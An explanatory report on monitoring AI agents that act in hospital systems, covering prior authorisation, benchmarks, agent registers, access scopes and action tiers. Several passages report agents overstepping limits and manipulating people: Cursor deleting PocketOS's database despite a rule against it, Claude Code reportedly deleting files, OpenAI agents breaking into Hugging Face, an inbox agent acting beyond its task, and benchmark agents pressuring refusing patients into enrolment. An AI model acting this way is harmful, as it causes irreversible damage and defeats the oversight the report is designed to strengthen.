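# Monitoring AI systems at scale as they move from advising people to acting in enterprise systems

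## What changes when an AI system acts on records instead of advising

Monitoring an AI system means measuring what it does after an organisation starts using it, and deciding from the results whether to leave it running, change it or stop it. Hospitals first monitored software that gave a person something to read. In 2026, hospitals and other organisations are also letting AI systems send messages, submit forms and change records, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it.

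### Records and advice

In a hospital, most of this happens in or around the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a health system keeps patient charts, orders, messages and schedules. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, from the US federal office for health information technology (ONC), defines the EHR a little more narrowly, as a digital version of the paper chart, with the patient's diagnoses, lab results, medications and physicians' notes over time. By 2024 more than 99% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system had adopted a certified EHR, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*; in 2008 fewer than 10% had fully electronic systems.

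An entry in a medical record is often an instruction as well as a description. A nurse gives the drug named in the order, and the next doctor takes the medication list into account when prescribing. Software that can write to the record can therefore change a patient's treatment.

Most AI systems in hospitals have been advisory systems, meaning that a person reads their output before anyone acts on it. The older kind produces a risk score. For example, a model uses data from the chart to estimate the chance that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and a nurse or doctor decides whether the patient needs a follow-up visit. ONC reported that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models of this kind in their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier.

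The newer kind produces text. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, describes a typical case. As a clinician looks at a lab or imaging result, Art, an assistant from the EHR vendor Epic, drafts a note that explains the result to the patient in plain language. The clinician then reviews and edits the note. In 2024, 31.5% of surveyed hospitals already used generative AI inside the EHR, according to TechTarget's *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI*.

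Both kinds of system make mistakes, but a person can stop a mistake before it affects the patient. A doctor can ignore a score that seems implausible, and a clinician who spots a wrong lab value in a draft can delete it before the draft is used.

### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in steps and can itself change records, send messages or submit requests. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe its work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened and adjusts, until it finishes the task, escalates it to a person or stops.

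Prior authorisation is a good example of the loop. Before giving certain care, a provider must get approval from the patient's insurer, and the wait is a long-standing complaint in American medicine. Epic is rolling out a tool that immediately tells doctors whether a procedure needs this approval, according to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026). The tool is advisory, so a person still handles the rest of the process, which an agent would do itself.

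Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan of a knee. The agent plans to find the insurer's criteria, gather the evidence and fill in the form. It then makes a tool call (a single request to another program) to get the last six months of notes from the EHR. It observes that the notes contain no proof that the patient has tried physiotherapy, which the insurer requires, so it adjusts and searches the scanned letters. If it finds a physiotherapist's letter, the agent attaches it, submits the request and finishes. If not, it can escalate the case to a member of staff, or a cap on the number of attempts can stop the run.

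Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), divide an agent into four parts: planning, action, reflection (checking outcomes and the agent's own behaviour) and memory (carrying context from one step to the next). For monitoring, the connections between these parts matter most. Each step uses the result of the previous one without a person reading it first, so an agent that takes the wrong patient's letter at step three will build the whole request on it.

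### From drafting to the medication list

Hospitals can give AI systems increasing power, from drafting text, to routing messages and submitting forms, to editing medication lists. Drafting is routine today. Some hospitals also let AI systems route messages and submit forms, though there is less evidence on uses with less human review. It is hard to find a hospital that lets an agent edit medication lists unattended.

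Clinical AI tools now draft orders as well as notes. Epic's charting tool listens to the visit, writes the note and queues orders for the clinician. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) reported that Oracle's competing agent drafts prescriptions, lab tests and referrals while the patient is still in the room. These drafts remain advice as long as a person must sign them, and Mboizi (2026) notes in *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review* that clinicians keep the final review.

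Routing means the system decides where something goes. For example, when a patient writes in about a rash, the software puts the message in the nurses' queue or the dermatologist's. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, lists inbox tools that do this among systems already in production, and reports that in some configurations they also send the reply. The chapter does not name the hospitals.

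It is harder to establish how independently agents submit forms. The same chapter describes prior authorisation agents that send requests to insurers without a person triggering them. *AI Agent Systems*, a technical survey from January 2026, says the dominant health care agent retrieves evidence, assembles the prior authorisation packet and proposes actions for a clinician to confirm. The best-documented named case also kept a person involved. Epic's *Real results right now* reports that Epic's billing assistant cut the time Summit Health needed to submit medication requests by 42%, and that users accepted 92% of its responses without edits. These are the vendor's own figures. Epic lists independent submission of appeals among its plans.

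The example of a fully agentic system in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* is software that works out what a patient should be taking and corrects the medication list. The paper calls for a person to approve every change and names no hospital that runs such a system. Carle Health, an eight-hospital system in Illinois, uses AI for a much narrower task. Siwicki reported in *AI-powered med history system improves care, reduces work at Carle Health* that the AI converts medication histories into structured entries in the EHR, which spares staff much of the typing.

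The count of organisations using AI to act rather than advise depends on what they call an agent. HIT Consultant (2025) reported in December that the research firm KLAS had found only one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed. Ten months later, Roberts and Kowalczyk wrote that health software already has agentic functions, often called automation and often used in administrative work that nobody has formally classed as clinical. Both can be right, because a hospital may well run a tool that routes and submits without listing it as an agent.

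AI agents are also entering use faster than they are being evaluated. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) found in *AI agents in clinical practice* that early deployments were concentrated in administration and that most of the agents they catalogued had no peer-reviewed evaluation. Meanwhile, agents are gaining access to more systems. Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that in October 2026 Epic introduced a way for its agents to read from and perform tasks in other companies' applications.

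### Approval before action and review afterwards

An organisation that runs an agent can require a person to approve each action before it takes effect, which is often called "human in the loop". Alternatively, it can let the agent act and have people review all or some of the actions later, which is called "human on the loop".

How much human review an agent gets depends on the volume of its actions as well as its power. The tiers in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* require approval for each medication change but make it optional for low-risk prior authorisation requests, because there are so many of them. The administrative agent, which has less power, can therefore end up with the least review. The chapter accepts review afterwards only where staff can easily reverse the action and unusual actions are flagged before they cause harm. A submitted request does not fit the first condition well,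 because any error is already in another company's system. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, would decide such cases by their consequences, placing a human check before grave or irreversible actions, while harm can still be prevented.

Utah plans to move from human approval of every AI prescription renewal to checks on only some of them. Since early 2026 the state has let a company called Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions and controlled substances, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. That phase was still running in August. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI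 prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The pilot's early figures show roughly how much that step matters. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. After a second doctor looked at the disputed ones, about 3% remained that neither doctor found appropriate on the information gathered. While a doctor must authorise every renewal, those are held for review. If doctors checked only 10% and the system did not improve, roughly nine in ten of them would go ahead without a doctor seeing them. The 3% is a rough number because the sample is small and the doctors were Doctronic's own, but the same share of inappropriate renewals would go unreviewed at any error rate above zero.

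### The delay before discovery

Requiring approval means that a person reviews each action before it happens. This doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, because people who have accepted a long run of good proposals tend to read the next one less closely. When review comes afterwards, a person sees the action only later, and most actions are never reviewed at all. Xu and colleagues describe a clinical example in which a transcription error that once produced a flawed note can, in an agent's workflow, lead directly to an automated medication order before a clinician intervenes.

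When an AI system acts on records, the time it takes to notice an error becomes as much a property of the system as its accuracy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable that matters.

Imagine a hospital whose agent submits 400 prior authorisation requests a day. Of these, 2% are wrong: they cite an outdated diagnosis, say, or leave out a test result that the insurer requires. Staff audit 20 requests a day, and the other 380 go out unread. If errors arrive at a steady rate and staff correct each one as soon as they find it, then

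wrong submissions outstanding = submissions per day × share wrong × days to discovery.

If errors take seven days to discover, 400 × 0.02 × 7 = 56 wrong requests are with insurers at any given moment, and nobody at the hospital knows which they are. If discovery takes one day, the number falls to 400 × 0.02 × 1 = 8. The agent's error rate is 2% in both cases. To get from 56 to 8 through accuracy alone, with discovery still taking a week, the hospital would have to cut that rate to below 0.3%.

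A hospital that waits for the insurer to find its mistakes could realistically wait seven days, because a federal rule gives insurers that long to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. Roberts and Kowalczyk ask who is responsible for a denial that arrives a week after a submission nobody reviewed, and whether the care team will hear of it in time to act. Some errors would take even longer to find. For example, if the insurer approved a request that named the wrong procedure, no denial would reveal the error.

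The sum counts errors but doesn't measure the harm they cause. A hospital that wanted to rank its risks would have to weight them, because one delayed course of chemotherapy matters more than fifty-six missing postcodes. If the same software had only drafted the requests, it would still have produced eight wrong ones a day, but a clerk would have seen them on screen and had a chance to fix them before they went out.

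### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Testing an agent before release is worthwhile, but it covers only cases that somebody has chosen, usually with known right answers, and it ends once somebody decides whether to release the system. It can still reveal serious weaknesses. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite a recent evaluation on long health care workflows, including prior authorisation, in which agents had the tools, policies and data they needed but completed the task from end to end only a fraction of the time. Performance fell further when the evaluators asked for the same tasks several times in a row.

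A good test result applies only to the conditions tested. Xu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks rely mostly on curated questions, simulated encounters and old records, which miss the variety of real clinical practice, such as documentation habits that differ between institutions, treatment protocols that change and patients with several illnesses at once. A system can also drift, meaning that its inputs, behaviour or accuracy change over time relative to an agreed baseline, and tests run before release cannot catch drift that begins afterwards.

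Monitoring works on live cases, where the right answer may be disputed or arrive late. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results, because otherwise a chart of error rates is only a record. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, ONC found that 79% carried out some evaluation or monitoring after implementation, while 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital did. This monitoring is a respectable base, but it was built for risk scores, and the 79% figure doesn't measure how often a bad result led anyone to change or withdraw a model.

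Measurements from the Utah pilot may well lead to a change in the system. Doctronic's system declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases and passed them to a doctor, and doctors judged it overly cautious in 31% of those. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the agreement rates from the first five months will apply to a version no longer in use, and the company will have to measure again.

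## How agents fail and why review can come too late

A doctor who reviews one of Doctronic's prescription renewals judges a single decision, but a prior authorisation agent makes a chain of decisions, and a mistake in the finished request may have been made several steps earlier. Agents therefore fail in some ways that advisory systems mostly don't, and some of their failures are complete within seconds.

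### How a hospital agent goes wrong

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes the main ways agents can fail in hospitals. Its cases are illustrations rather than reported incidents, but each follows from how agents work.

Errors can pass from one agent to the next. The chapter describes a hypothetical diagnostic agent that feeds a scheduling agent, which in turn triggers a prior authorisation agent. If a doctor writes "rule out rheumatoid arthritis" and the diagnostic agent records rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis, the scheduling agent books a rheumatology visit and the authorisation agent asks the insurer to approve an expensive drug, each treating what it receives as settled. A clerk who checks the drug request against the patient's problem list will find that they agree, because both come from the same misreading. Adding an agent to check the others may not help much because, according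 to the chapter, models tend to side with the latest authoritative input instead of reasoning independently.

An agent can also act outside its assigned task. In the chapter's example, an agent with permission to route inbox messages infers, while routing one, that a test result needs follow-up, and drafts a message to the patient that the clinician never requested. An error log would not show this, because the software has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

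OpenAI reports progress on a related problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement on the company's own test, but the inbox agent's situation was different because it met no obstacle and did something helpful that nobody had asked for.

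An agent can make a mistake by acting on data that is out of date. Roberts and Kowalczyk describe an agent that could identify a patient for a colonoscopy, contact them, book a slot and trigger the preparation instructions. If the agent read the chart at seven in the morning and a doctor cancelled the procedure at nine, a message sent at ten would tell the patient to fast unnecessarily, which is risky for someone on insulin. Because the instructions would have been correct at seven, a reviewer has to know when the agent read the chart, as well as what it read, to find the error.

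Finally, staff may not know what the agent can do. A clinician might discover that it sent a message or changed a list without being asked. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* counts this as a safety event even when the action was correct, because people can't supervise an agent if they don't know what it may do. For example, a clerk who doesn't know that the hospital's agent resubmits denied requests might correct a diagnosis and resubmit the request by hand, leaving the insurer with two contradictory versions.

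### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to submit a request and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, then

chance of a correct run = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

About 18% of requests would contain at least one error. At 400 requests a day, that is 73 wrong requests, compared with eight in the earlier example. To keep wrong requests to 2%, the agent would have to get each of the ten steps right 99.8% of the time.

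Errors are rarely independent. A badly scanned letter or an unusual case can cause several mistakes in the same run, which leaves more of the other runs without errors. If each of the ten steps is right 98% of the time overall, the share of correct runs must lie between 80% and 98%. It is 98% when all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, and 80% when no run contains more than one error, because the ten 2% risks then add up to 20%.

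The 98% may not hold over a long run, though. An agent that loses track of earlier information gets less reliable as it goes on, so a figure from short tasks will overstate its reliability on long ones.

In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) measured agents' success on both single steps and whole tasks. They built a mock EHR, two insurer portals and a fax system, drawing on more than 100 hours of watching staff at work. They gave agents 135 administrative tasks, divided into 1,698 checkable subtasks, or about 12.6 per task. The agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own screen-control software got 82.8% of the subtasks right, but completed only 26.7% of the whole tasks, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark scores. It would have completed roughly 9% if its errors had been independent, so the errors were clustered in some of the tasks.

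The same agent got 96% of information retrieval subtasks right but only 66% of those that complete a task, such as submitting a form or sending a fax. Some of these failures only leave work undone. Others are worse, because agents sometimes tried to submit or fax incomplete documents when they should have stopped, according to Stanford Medicine's *the 1 trillion problem ai still cant yet solve* (2026).

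When Bedi and colleagues read failed runs by hand, they found that agents often realized late in a task that they needed something from the EHR. A person would go back and get it, but the agents rarely did. They also avoided downloading and attaching files, and often failed to write down details they would need later, although the researchers had given them a place for notes.

### Longer workflows and repeated runs

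*CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) reports the evaluation that Roberts and Kowalczyk cite. It simulated 20 health care applications, gave agents 87 tools for operating them, and supplied a handbook of 1,290 documents on workflows, medical criteria and insurance rules. The 75 tasks are split equally among requesting prior authorisation for a provider, reviewing such requests for an insurer, and managing care by contacting patients and writing care plans. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish one. An agent passes a task only if the final records satisfy a set of fixed checks and a language model also accepts the written work.

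The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and agent software and ran each task three times. Because they used different models for different parts of the study, only rows with the same model can be compared fairly.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 tasks, one at a time | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% |
| The same tasks, counting only those completed in all three runs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% |
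| All 75 tasks, one at a time | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9%; 24.4% |
| The same tasks, queued 25 to a session | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% on average |
| 23 prior authorisation tasks, provider's side only | GPT-5.5 | 30.4% |
| The same 23 tasks, with a second agent acting for the insurer | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

If Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, had had the same 28% chance of success in every run, it would have completed about 2% of tasks in all three runs (0.28³). It completed 18.7% (14 of 75), because it was dependable on a small group of tasks and poor on most of the rest. A hospital could make good use of such an agent if it knew in advance which cases the agent would handle reliably. Rerunning the failed cases would help less.

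The result for queued tasks is more worrying for a hospital with 400 requests to process. Both agents opened case after case, saved partial work and left most of the work unfinished. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. Starting a new session for each request should prevent much of this.

The completion rate fell to zero when a second agent acted for the insurer. This test was stricter because a run passed only if both sides satisfied every check. Most runs stalled before the insurer's side finished the medical director's decision.

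Chen and colleagues also sorted 5,886 failed runs by cause. In 39%, the agent left out a required final action, got stuck or gave up. A hospital could find many of these by checking the requests its agent started against those it finished. Clinical reasoning errors (35%) and failures to follow policy (13%) are harder to spot because the work can look complete. Invented facts, the failure people often associate with language models, caused less than 1%.

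In 337 of the failed runs, a simulated patient refused to join a care programme and the agent kept reframing the offer until the patient said yes. A hospital that monitored its agent by counting enrolments would have recorded these runs as successes.

The scores are rough. When the researchers had a different language model judge the work, the best agent's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. They deliberately chose long tasks and describe the benchmark as a stress test, so agents should do better on a hospital's simpler requests.

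### What newer models change

Scores have risen since those tests. backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports a record CHI-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent in the original HealthAdminBench study completed 36.3% of tasks. By June 2026, Steel.dev listed Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 51.9%. Anthropic, which makes both models, ran that test in its own set-up and gave the models written guides to each portal. It warns against comparing the result directly with the earlier ones.

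The set-up can matter as much as the model. In the study's standard set-up, the older Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 14.8% to 51.9% when it received a structured description of each screen instead of a picture, though real insurer portals seldom provide descriptions that clean. Steel.dev also reports that step-by-step instructions for the specific task raised agents above 90%. Agents can evidently do well on a routine that somebody has already worked out, which is encouraging for a hospital with a narrow, repetitive task.

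The latest result comes from OpenAI's own evaluation in November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated 99% of GPT-6 Astra's actions clinically safe across 325 simulated EHR inbox tasks. Physicians found its work very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. In one task the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver. It left the message unsent and the chart notes unsigned, so a clinician still had to act before the instructions reached the caregiver.

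A safety rating measures something different from a completion rate, so the 99% can't be compared directly with the 52%. If 1% of cases were unsafe in a system that handled 400 a day, monitoring would still have to catch four unsafe cases a day. OpenAI is already offering the technology for work that takes effect outside the hospital. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) lists authorisation requests and referrals among the uses it is developing with health care companies, and says that customers can configure approvals and the agent's access.

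### Deletions that took seconds

The best-documented accidents with agents come from software companies. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task for the company, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem.

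Mallett does not say what permissions PocketOS had granted, but the agent had enough access to delete live data. During the 30-hour outage, car rental companies lost access to customer records and bookings. PocketOS recovered the data two days after the deletion.

The agent reportedly had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Afterwards it listed the rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whatever the cause. The deletion shows that the rule wasn't enough to stop the agent.

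The evidence for a similar accident in September 2026 is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's allegation on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, so the cause and the amount of recoverable work are hard to establish. If the account is right, the agent was able to delete files in the live project.

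Nobody could have read an alert and intervened within nine seconds. Someone watching Claude Code might have saved some of the files, and an automatic limit would have saved nearly all of them. The agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second at a steady pace. A rule that checked once a second and paused the agent after 100 deletions would have kept the loss below 500 files. The same rule would not have helped PocketOS if, as seems likely, a single command deleted the volume. Only prevention would have worked there, such as withholding permission to delete or requiring a person to confirm the command.

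A prior authorisation agent is much slower. At 400 requests in an eight-hour day, it sends one every 72 seconds, which leaves time to stop it between requests. It is hard to know when to stop it, though, because a request with the wrong diagnosis looks like any other, whereas people soon notice a missing database. If an insurer changed its form and the agent began putting the diagnosis in the wrong field, the agent would send 50 bad requests an hour until someone noticed. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that agents act too fast for anyone to watch each step, so people have to supervise them through the record of those steps.

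A hospital can't use these accidents to estimate how often to expect trouble. Coding agents often have broad powers over files, and a deleted database is more likely to make the news than a missing physiotherapy letter. There are fewer public reports from hospitals, which could mean that their agents do less harm or that fewer people notice and publish it. Vendors' incident counts alone don't give a failure rate either. Ten incidents would be much more alarming in a thousand runs than in ten million, and a vendor may never hear of errors that its customers miss.

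### Comparing agents with people

People also make mistakes in this work, so an agent's error rate should be compared with that of the staff who would otherwise do it. Chen and colleagues do not yet have a strong human baseline for their tasks. Annotators worked through every case to produce the reference solution, which shows that a person can complete the tasks but not how often a busy clerk would. Clerks very likely finish more than 28% of their requests, but when an agent's error rate is near 2%, theirs could be higher or lower. If the hospital's clerks got 3% of requests wrong before the agent arrived, switching it off would add four wrong requests a day.

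Many administrative actions are reversible, and Roberts and Kowalczyk give this as one reason why referral intake, prior authorisation and similar work suit agents. A clerk can withdraw a request or send a missing letter. But someone has to notice the error first, and correcting the request doesn't undo the patient's week of delay. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers had to manage without their bookings in the meantime.

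An agent and a team of clerks carry different risks even at the same error rate. Ten clerks tend to make different mistakes, and a clerk who is unsure can ask a colleague. A single agent can apply the same misreading to every request of a certain type until someone corrects it. A hospital that wants to compare the two error rates should measure its clerks' rate before the agent takes over, because clerks will prepare few requests alone after that.

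## Listing the agents and deciding what to observe

A hospital has to know that an agent exists before it can measure the agent's error rate. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health care security and AI officials, conducted for Imprivata, which sells digital security. In the survey, 72% of officials reported AI tools or agents going into use without formal IT approval. That figure is the share of officials who reported unapproved use of either advisory tools or agents, not the share of agents that lack approval. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them.

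Such an agent can do harm with ordinary powers. Bettelheim describes a meeting assistant from the company Otter that joined a hospital doctors' meeting in Ontario in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

A hospital needs a register that lists every agent it runs, what each one can do, and who is responsible for it.

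### Finding the agents

Asking each department which agents it uses is an obvious first step, but people will leave out anything they think of as automation. Permissions are better evidence because software generally needs an account or an access token (a digital credential that lets one program use another) to use a hospital's data, and granting one usually leaves a record. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends checking the EHR's own registry of connected applications to see each tool's access. A hospital could start with the applications that can write to the record and find out what each one does with that access.

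Staff can also connect tools themselves by clicking "allow" in a browser. Okta's *AI agent discovery* describes a browser plug-in that records each approval as it happens, including the app, the person who granted access and the permissions the app received. The plug-in runs only in browsers the organisation manages, so it would miss a doctor who connects a tool from a home laptop.

Large software suites have their own agent registries. According to Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry*, agents built by Microsoft or made by customers in its Copilot Studio appear in the registry automatically. Other agents can be harder to find. *Control 1.2 — Portal Walkthrough*, a guide for financial firms, covers seven Microsoft administration screens for creating, approving or retiring agents and connected apps. A hospital also runs software from many other companies.

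An IT team can run some useful searches without a special product. It can list access tokens that never expire and service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people) that have no owner. It can also look for network traffic to AI companies from outside a browser session, which suggests that a program, not a person, is calling the model.

Developers often already collect telemetry, the technical data that programs record as they run, to find faults in their AI systems. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes scanning this data automatically and adding any unknown system to the register. The design uses read-only access and leaves out the text of prompts, which in a hospital can contain patient data. But it can only find systems that somebody has connected to a telemetry tool, so it would miss a vendor's agent that calls its model from the vendor's own servers.

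An agent is hardest to find when it works through a clerk's login, because the electronic health record then lists its actions as the clerk's. This can easily happen with agents that operate a screen as a person would. Giving every agent its own identity would fix this, but there is no settled way to do it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, was still asking companies how to identify agents and what information about each one is essential.

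Every method has blind spots, so it makes sense to run several and compare the results with the register. When an unknown agent turns up, it is often better to start by removing its write access while somebody finds out who uses it and for what. Switching it off at once may not be the safest response, because if staff depend on it for referrals, those will stop too.

### What an entry contains

The entry for the prior authorisation agent in the running example might look like this.

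| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The authorisation manager, by name, and a deputy |
| Purpose | Prepare and submit requests for scans and outpatient procedures |
| Can read | Orders, diagnoses, test results, notes, scanned letters |
| Can write | Insurers' request forms; a status note in the EHR |
| Vendor and model | The vendor's name, the exact model version and the date it last changed |
| Action tier | 3 for routine requests, 4 for urgent ones |
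| Fallback | Clerks submit urgent requests by hand; routine requests wait |

The register should include the model version because a vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name or appearance, and error rates measured on the old model would then no longer apply.

The fallback entry has to state which requests will wait, not just that "staff will do it by hand." If a clerk needs 15 minutes for each request, 400 requests a day take 100 hours, or more than twelve full shifts. A hospital that has moved its clerks to other work can't find those hours at short notice.

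### Limiting what an agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs for its task. The prior authorisation agent needs to read diagnoses and test results, but not to change a medication list.

EHRs usually enforce this with SMART on FHIR. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, divides a chart into types of record, such as Condition for diagnoses and Observation for test results. SMART adds permissions called scopes. In the current version of SMART, the scope "patient/Observation.rs" lets an application read (r) and search (s) one patient's observations, and other letters stand for creating, updating and deleting. The agent presents an access token that lists its scopes, and the EHR refuses any request outside them.

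While looking for evidence of physiotherapy, the agent might notice an outdated drug on the patient's medication list and try to remove it. If the agent has no scope for changing medications, the attempt fails whatever its reasoning. A written instruction not to change the list gives much weaker protection, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

Scopes control which records an agent can use but not whether it uses them correctly, so an agent with permission to read scanned letters can still attach the wrong one. An agent that works in the background for the whole hospital may also have access to every patient's chart. The hospital can reduce this risk by issuing a short-lived token for one patient at a time. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, similarly told Bettelheim that an agent's credentials should let it do a task only for a specified time. SMART scopes also don't apply outside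 the EHR. The insurer's portal has its own login and permissions, which somebody has to restrict separately.

Commercial tools often request broad access at installation because it makes them easier to connect. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to negotiate before they buy for the minimum access the product needs to work as advertised.

### Sorting actions into tiers

An agent's permitted actions can differ widely in risk. An action tier groups actions that carry similar risk and need the same controls. The most important properties are whether staff can reverse the action, how many people or organisations it affects, and how long an error is likely to go unnoticed. The worst of the three should decide the tier, because an action that is easy to reverse is still dangerous if nobody discovers the error for a month.

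The table applies these properties to actions that *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* ranks. The table's controls largely follow that chapter's, and the tier numbers and discovery times are illustrative.

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Time to discovery | Tier and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a chart | Nothing to reverse | None if the data stays put | Not applicable | 1: limited access, logging |
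| Route a message to a queue | Yes | One patient | Hours | 2: review afterwards |
| Submit a routine prior authorisation request | Partly, by withdrawing it | One patient and an insurer | Up to a week, or never | 3: checks before sending, review afterwards, a tested way to pause |
| Send a message to a patient | No | One patient | Hours to days | 4: approval before action |
| Change the medication list | Yes, but a nurse or doctor may act on it first | Everyone who treats the patient | Hours to months | 4: approval before action |
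| Place an order | Only until someone carries it out | One patient, several departments | Minutes to days | 4: approval before action |

The chapter suggests only summary-level logging when an agent reads the EHR, which looks too light. It also says that an agent's queries should leave the same record as a clinician's. That fuller record is better, because staff need it to trace an action back to stale data.

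Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, also ties an agent's risk to the scope and reversibility of its actions, and adds the agent's level of autonomy as a factor. In a tier system, it is better to set autonomy according to the tier than to use it to assign the tier. The hospital first judges how much damage an action could do, then decides how freely the agent may take it.

Tiers should apply to specific actions, because a broad label such as "scheduling" can hide a serious one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. In a hospital, booking an empty slot is easy to undo, but cancelling an appointment may not be, because someone else may have taken the slot by the time anyone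 notices.

Hospitals are more used to ranking systems by the sensitivity of their data, since privacy law pushes them to, but this can give almost the opposite order to ranking by action tier. An agent that summarises psychiatric notes for a doctor handles some of the hospital's most sensitive data but changes nothing, while one that cancels appointments needs little more than names and times and could make a patient miss a biopsy. Hospitals should keep both rankings, using data sensitivity to decide what an agent may read and where it may send the information, and the action tier to decide who checks its work. The Ontario assistant might have looked like a harmless note-taker under action tiers alone, but all the damage it did came from disclosing information.

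The same type of action can fall into different tiers. The hospital in the running example puts urgent requests in tier 4 because a week's delay matters far more before chemotherapy than before a knee scan. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. For the hospital, that would mean starting with routine requests and adding others as the evidence builds up.

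### Stanford's three kinds of measure

The tier shows how closely to watch an agent, but the hospital still has to decide what to measure. Stanford Health Care uses the framework in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a requirement to take specific action when a system fails to behave as intended. Each system has a monitoring plan that states what staff measure, when they review it, who must act if a measure changes and what that person should do.

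The measures cover system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means that the software runs without errors and that changes in the surrounding IT have not disrupted it. Performance means that its output stays accurate as changes in medical practice alter the data. Impact means that it still benefits patients and clinicians.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to seven Stanford automations that each run fixed instructions over patient records. One uses a language model to find inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care, and a clinician then decides whether to act.

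For system integrity, the team logs response times, errors and the number of records processed. It also periodically re-extracts some of the patient records in its test set and compares them with the stored copies. This can reveal a broken data feed, or a change in how clinicians document, even when every job finishes without an error. In that case, it makes sense to repair the data before blaming the model.

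To monitor performance, the team has clinicians record whether they agree with each suggestion as they work. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions on which they gave feedback, and the team adds their judgements to the test set. Whenever a vendor updates or withdraws a model, the team reruns the test to decide whether to update or replace the model behind the automation.

To measure impact, the team tracks what happens to the patients. Of those whom clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice care. This figure could be low even if the screen works well, because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit and some flagged patients are likely to become suitable only later. If referrals fell, the team should ask the hospice team why before changing the software.

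An agreement rate that is acceptable for one system can be alarming for another. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery deliberately flags many patients so that it misses few, and its target is for reviewers to confirm just 10% of the flags. The same rate would be a serious failure for the hospice screen.

Stanford's experience also shows why a hospital can't rely on users to report errors. About 5% of people who used its chat tool for patient records left feedback, and two-thirds of that was positive. When the team checked 719 of the tool's summaries with an automated method, it found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record did not support. Many users may have missed the errors or lacked the time to report them.

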